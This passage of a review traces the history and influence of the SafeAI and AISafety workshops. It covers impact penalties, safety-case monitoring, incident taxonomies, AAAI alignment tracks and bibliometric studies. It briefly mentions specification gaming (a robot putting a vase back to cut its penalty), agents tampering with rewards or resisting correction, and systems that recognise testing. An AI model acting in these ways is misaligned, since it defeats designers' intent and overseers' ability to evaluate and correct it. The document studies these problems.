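where R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, s is the actual state of the world, b is a baseline state for comparison, and d measures how far apart the two are. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

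Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel by a shortcut that breaks a vase, or 8 points for taking a detour. The baseline is the room as it would be if the robot did nothing, and d is the number of objects that differ from the baseline. The parcel counts toward d because the robot has moved it.

| Plan | R_spec | d | R if λ = 1 | R if λ = 5 | R if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, vase broken | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | −10 |
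| Detour, vase intact | 8 | 1 | 7 | 3 | −2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot behaves well only if λ is between 2 and 8. Below that range it breaks the vase, and above that range it does nothing. Designers often begin with a high λ and lower it until the agent starts to work. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that if the steps are too large, the agent can go straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

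The choice of baseline also causes problems. If a robot's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, the vase breaks in the baseline where the robot does nothing. The robot can rescue the vase, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. An alternative is to compare each action with doing nothing from the previous moment onward. This removes the incentive to undo the task, but also the incentive to undo harm. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping is penalized for letting in the wind when it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing it again. Doing nothing may also be unsafe, for example when the agent is driving a car on a motorway.

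A penalty on the size of a change also ignores whether the change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues described a chemical plant penalized for the total mass of its waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. To fix this, the designer has to specify which changes matter, a task the penalty was supposed to avoid. Their examples are good evidence that no existing version was ready for general use, although they can't show how often these failures would happen in practice.

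This line of research appeared at both workshops and at larger venues. Two of the penalties that Lindner and colleagues analysed came from papers at AISafety 2019. Krakovna and her co-authors measured how many states the agent could no longer reach, so breaking a vase counts for more than moving a parcel. Turner and his co-authors measured changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Turner's paper appeared again in 2020 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and both groups published follow-up work at NeurIPS the same year. The paper by Lindner and colleagues seems to have appeared only at a workshop.

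### Safety after deployment

Engineers have a related problem with systems that change after they go into use. Before deployment, they write a safety case, a document that explains why the system is considered safe. Retraining a model produces a new model, and even a small change in the training data can affect it unpredictably. Under current practice, the engineers then have to repeat the whole assessment.

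*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (SafeAI 2023), suggests repeating only the parts of the assurance process that a change affects. It adds three phases around the six stages of AMLAS, a University of York method for writing safety cases for machine learning. Those stages run from defining the component's safety role to deploying it.

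In the first phase, the engineers write the safety case, check it for assumptions that could stop being true, and then build a monitor for each. If a speech recognizer was trained only on adult voices, for example, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. If an argument assumes that a vehicle meets some type of object once in ten hours, a monitor can count how often the classifier reports one. Monitors often have to work without access to the right answer, but context can help. If a car reads a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway, the reading is probably wrong.

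The second phase begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model. People then judge how the change affects the safety case. They may not need to retrain the model, since they could restrict where the system operates instead.

If the engineers retrain the network, the third phase is based on transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers fixed and train only the others. The engineers would keep the parts of the safety case that concern old data and fixed layers, and redo the rest.

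The proposal for monitoring is practical and easy to follow. The saving in the third phase is much less certain. Fixed layers feed into retrained ones, so the whole network can behave differently even if most of it hasn't changed. Picardi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no strategy yet for assuring part of a retrained model, and they didn't try the process on a real system.

The York group has continued this work in journals and published guidance, although the proposal itself doesn't seem to have a journal version. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, published in the magazine *Computer*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argued that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes" but that engineers need to supplement them. This is a milder position than that of the 2019 AISafety call, which described assumptions as "inadequate". *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous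 systems* (Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) covers the broader subject in the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*. In July 2026 Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues issued version 1.1 of their *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which deals with whole systems.

Engineers also learn from accidents. Aviation has long required incident reports with an analysis of the causes, but AI has no equivalent, so researchers often have to rely on news stories. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, which they presented at SafeAI 2023, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tried to infer technical causes from the public reports in the AI Incident Database. Their paper connects the two sides of the field, since they justified the work by the danger that advanced AI poses to humanity but used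 a method much closer to accident investigation.

They labelled each incident with the system's goal, the methods it used and the likely technical causes of the failure. The goal, such as translation or face recognition, is usually clear from the news report. The labeller then uses expert knowledge and earlier incidents with the same goal to work out which methods the system probably used. The goal and methods together suggest the likely causes, such as a change in the data since training. Each label is marked "known" or "potential", with a comment explaining the choice and a link to the relevant passage in the report.

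Pittaras and McGregor had labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database. On average, an incident had 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 causes. Slightly more than half of all labels were only "potential", so a tally of the most common causes would partly count expert guesses. A wrong guess about one translation system could also be repeated for the next, because earlier guesses are used as evidence. Pittaras and McGregor did not report how often different experts chose the same labels, though they suggested agreement as a quality check for later versions.

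The comments and linked passages at least let others find and correct such errors. McGregor had already described the database in a larger venue, AAAI's main proceedings, in 2021. The taxonomy appeared at the workshop two years later as preliminary work, which its authors planned to open to outside contributors.

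## What influence the workshops had

There is little direct evidence that SafeAI and AISafety changed the field beyond the papers they published. The organizers planned a shared map of AI safety but don't seem to have finished it. AAAI later added a dedicated safety track to its main conference, apparently without crediting the workshops. Nobody seems to have measured whether the meetings led engineers and alignment researchers to work together.

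### The AI Safety Landscape

The most ambitious project to come out of the workshops was the AI Safety Landscape. The organizers wanted it to cover the field's terms and subfields, along with each subfield's needs, methods and gaps. They held its first meeting on the second day of AISafety 2019 in Macao. According to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019 Workshop*, the first day was for general papers and the second for Landscape talks and discussions, with McDermid among the speakers.

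The second meeting took place on 6 February 2020 at Bloomberg's offices, the day before SafeAI 2020 in New York. *AI Safety Landscape*, a set of slides from that month by Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, reported that the participants wanted an online, interactive knowledge base for researchers, engineers, regulators, journalists and the general public. Each group would see the parts it needed. The participants weren't sure whether it should be a wiki, and they hoped it would provide a basis for technical standards.

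The participants had not settled what the map should contain. Several maps already existed, including one from the Future of Life Institute and a "body of knowledge" from York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which McDermid directed. They discussed whether to build on these or start from scratch. They also noticed that the draft categories left out policy and governance, and asked whether ethics should be its own category.

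They also discussed whether to include AGI. The argument for including it was that some of its safety problems, such as value alignment and explainability, already occur in current systems. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical and that some of its problems would appear only in much more powerful systems, so including them might be of little use to engineers and regulators in the near term. Espinoza and colleagues recorded both arguments but no decision.

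The argument for leaving AGI out of the map was reasonable if the map was mainly a tool for engineers, but doing so would have removed the subject that had brought many alignment researchers to the workshops. The proposal to show different users different parts of the map could have solved this, though it would have meant more work.

People from over a dozen organizations promised to contribute. The likely main contributors were York's programme, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, and DEEL, a French-Canadian project on dependable machine learning. All three were much closer to engineering than to alignment research. The organizers planned to publish a specification within a couple of months, covering the knowledge base's form, its categories, and how to govern and sustain it, and then to meet again at IJCAI 2020 in Japan.

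The pandemic prevented the meeting in Japan, which probably hurt a project that relied on meeting face to face. The project next appears in ConsortiumInfo.org, a directory of standards organizations. *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), the directory's entry, describes a body that develops a "consensus-based knowledge base" on AI safety, which closely matches the plan from New York. The entry lists the consortium as "Active", but it is dated October 2021 and the directory has not updated it since that day, so it isn't evidence of the consortium's status in later years.

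Neither the specification nor the knowledge base seems to have been published, and there is no sign that anyone still maintains the project. By 2022 the workshops had also stopped inviting Landscape papers. York's programme had a narrower task and did better. Its researchers still issue guidance on autonomous systems, although they began that work independently of the Landscape.

### AAAI's special tracks

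A special track is a part of the main conference with its own call for papers and reviewing criteria. Its papers appear in the main proceedings, which carry more prestige than a workshop volume. AAAI's first safety track was on Safe and Robust AI. AI-CARING, a US research institute whose member Reid Simmons co-chaired the track, described it as "new for AAAI-23". SafeAI met for the last time at that conference.

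| Conference | Safety track | Pages | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-23 | Safe and Robust AI | – | – |
| AAAI-24 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI | 976 | roughly 105 (estimate) |
| AAAI-25 | AI Alignment | 586 | roughly 65 (estimate) |
| AAAI-26 | AI Alignment | 979 | 106 |
| AAAI-27 | AI Alignment | not yet published | not yet published |

The 2026 count comes from dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026). Papers in that track averaged 9.2 pages. The 2024 and 2025 estimates divide the page totals in the printed volume *38th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-24)* (2024) and in the 2025 proceedings from AAAI (2025) by that average. The 2024 estimate may be slightly high, since a printed volume also includes front matter.

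These tracks were far larger than the workshops. The four SafeAI editions with known figures accepted 55 full papers in total, and the alignment track published almost twice as many in 2026 alone. The alignment track was still a small part of AAAI, whose main track received nearly 29,000 submissions that year (AAAI, 2026).

The subject of the tracks also changed. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* for 2024 included safe control, formal methods, checking systems while they run, and safe interaction between people and machines among its topics. Most of these topics would have suited the engineers at SafeAI. A year later AAAI replaced this track with one on alignment. The new track's topics for 2026 included value alignment, human oversight of very capable systems, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), governance and superintelligence.

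In the call for that year, AAAI (2025) wrote that it wanted to put these problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". This is close to CSER's hope in 2019 that workshops would embed safety in the wider field. The AAAI (2026) call for 2027 also covers AI systems that do AI research and systems that recognize when someone is testing them. Within seven years, ordinary conference topics had come to include problems that the Landscape participants had thought might be too remote for engineers.

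The workshops could have contributed to this change. The best evidence for their influence is the 2023 track. Papers for it were due in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so public excitement over chatbots can't explain why AAAI created it. By then SafeAI had met at AAAI four times and shown that there was a steady supply of papers.

But AAAI's calls for 2024, 2026 and 2027 don't mention SafeAI or AISafety, and there seems to be no statement from AAAI or the track chairs connecting the tracks to the workshops. None of the track chairs named in these calls had organized either workshop, though two had links to other AAAI workshops. Balaraman Ravindran, a co-chair in 2024, also chaired a workshop on deployable AI at the same conference. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a chair of the alignment track in 2026 and 2027, was lead author on "The Off-Switch Game", from AAAI's 2017 workshop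 on ethics. SafeAI's influence on the tracks is therefore plausible but unproven. AAAI would probably have created an alignment track by 2025 even without SafeAI, because interest in the subject had grown so much.

The tracks also took over only part of what the workshops did. They offer authors a better publication, but papers must fit the main conference's format, and people in industry can't submit a one-page talk proposal as they could for the workshops. Reviewers for the alignment track judge how well a paper engages with earlier alignment research, which suits the track but favours people already in the field. Nearly half of the 106 titles from 2026 mention language models, and only one contains the word "assurance". None of the papers has an organizer of SafeAI or AISafety among its authors.

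### The end of the series and the newer workshops

SafeAI did not return to AAAI in 2024. None of the 35 workshops numbered in that year's programme, one of which was later cancelled, had that title. SafeAI is also missing from AAAI's published list for 2025. That list omits a few of the 49 workshops that Aha and colleagues counted, but there is no sign of a SafeAI edition in 2025 or 2026.

AISafety lasted a year longer than SafeAI. It is on IJCAI's workshop list for 2024 but not on those for 2025 or 2026, though the 2025 list skips seven numbers and the 2026 list is not quite complete. The organizers don't seem to have announced or explained the end of either series. The 11 submissions to AISafety in 2024 suggest that lack of demand was at least part of the reason. AISafety also had competition that year from separate IJCAI workshops on trustworthy AI, critical infrastructure, and "AI Governance: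 Alignment, Morality and Law".

The reason SafeAI stopped is less clear, because its last edition received 48 submissions, its highest known number. The new special track may have drawn away some authors, who could now send safety papers to the main conference. The organizers may also have had less time, since several of them were running two workshops a year without pay.

Other workshops on safety soon filled much of the gap:

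- **AAAI-25** hosted the governance workshop from IJCAI 2024, another on datasets and evaluators of AI safety, and "Post-Singularity Symbiosis", on preparing for a world with superintelligence.
- **AAAI-26** hosted the third workshop in a different governance series, AIGOV, on "safe, aligned, and accountable AI systems". A day later came AAAI 2026 Workshop on Trust and Control in Agentic AI's *How Can We Trust and Control Agentic AI?*, about language models that use tools and act with little supervision.
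- **IJCAI-ECAI 2026** hosted SAFER, which set out to write a roadmap for trustworthy AI agents, and RobustifAI, on making generative AI reliable. It also had two-day workshops on safe physical AI and on trustworthy AI.

The workshop on safe physical AI is probably the closest in subject to the engineering side of AISafety, and SAFER's roadmap is a little like the Landscape, but neither appears to be a successor to AISafety. IJCAI's 2026 workshop on "AIGC Safety" (AIGC stands for AI-generated content) doesn't appear to be one either, despite its similar name. It was in its second edition, whereas AISafety had already had six.

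Safety had a larger place at both conferences after the two series ended than when they began, so it is hard to attribute any failure of the workshops to declining interest at the conferences. The workshops may not have caused this growth, since AAAI already had several other workshops on related topics in 2022.

### Contact between research communities

Two studies from 2025 give some idea of how divided or varied safety research was, but neither can show whether the workshops brought its communities closer together.

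In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the results. This left 6,442 papers, of which 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms and 9.5% both.

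They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a collaboration between the two groups counts against each group separately but only once in the total. The percentages imply about 2.77 collaborations within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every one between the groups, so 4.91 out of every 5.91 collaborations, or 83.1%, are within a single group.

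This calculation doesn't account for authors who had worked on both subjects, so the 83.1% apparently excludes them, although they made up 51% of the network. The figure is good evidence that specialists mostly work with others in their own subject, but it makes the field as a whole look more divided than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also found that a few authors provide much of the connection between the two groups. The best-connected 1% were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors rather than from the split between the fields. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

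SafeAI and AISafety mainly tried to connect safety engineers with AI and alignment researchers, which is a different divide. A paper on robust image recognition and one on power-seeking agents would both count as safety in the study. Its twelve conferences include AAAI but not IJCAI, and it covers workshop papers only if they appeared in a conference's own proceedings. SafeAI published through CEUR-WS, so its papers are almost certainly missing. The data also begin in 2020, a year after the first SafeAI, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

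In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed the topics of peer-reviewed AI safety research. They searched the citation databases Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the combined set after reading them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noisy data and outliers, and other large groups were about poor monitoring and badly specified systems. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. It included the few papers that directly discussed threats to human existence. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older kinds of technological safety, and that presenting it mainly as a matter of existential risk could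 put off people who have something to contribute.

Robustness was also the largest subject among the workshops' papers. The search is weaker evidence about the whole field than it may seem, because it mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much alignment research first appears. A search for "robust" will also find many papers on noisy data that may not have been intended as safety research.

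Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's sample of 383 papers could include some from SafeAI and AISafety, because Scopus indexes CEUR-WS. But they didn't compare venues, and they suggested that future reviews include more material from workshops. They also excluded papers specific to one application, which would remove some of the industrial work that the workshops' organizers wanted to attract. Publications in the sample had been growing since 2016, three years before the first SafeAI, so the workshops can't have started the trend.

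The workshops put engineers and alignment researchers on the same committees and programmes, but the variety of subjects doesn't show that the two groups talk to each other. Someone could test whether the workshops had a lasting effect by checking whether participants later wrote with or cited people from the other group more often than similar researchers who never attended. The proceedings and committee lists needed for this are public, but nobody seems to have done it.
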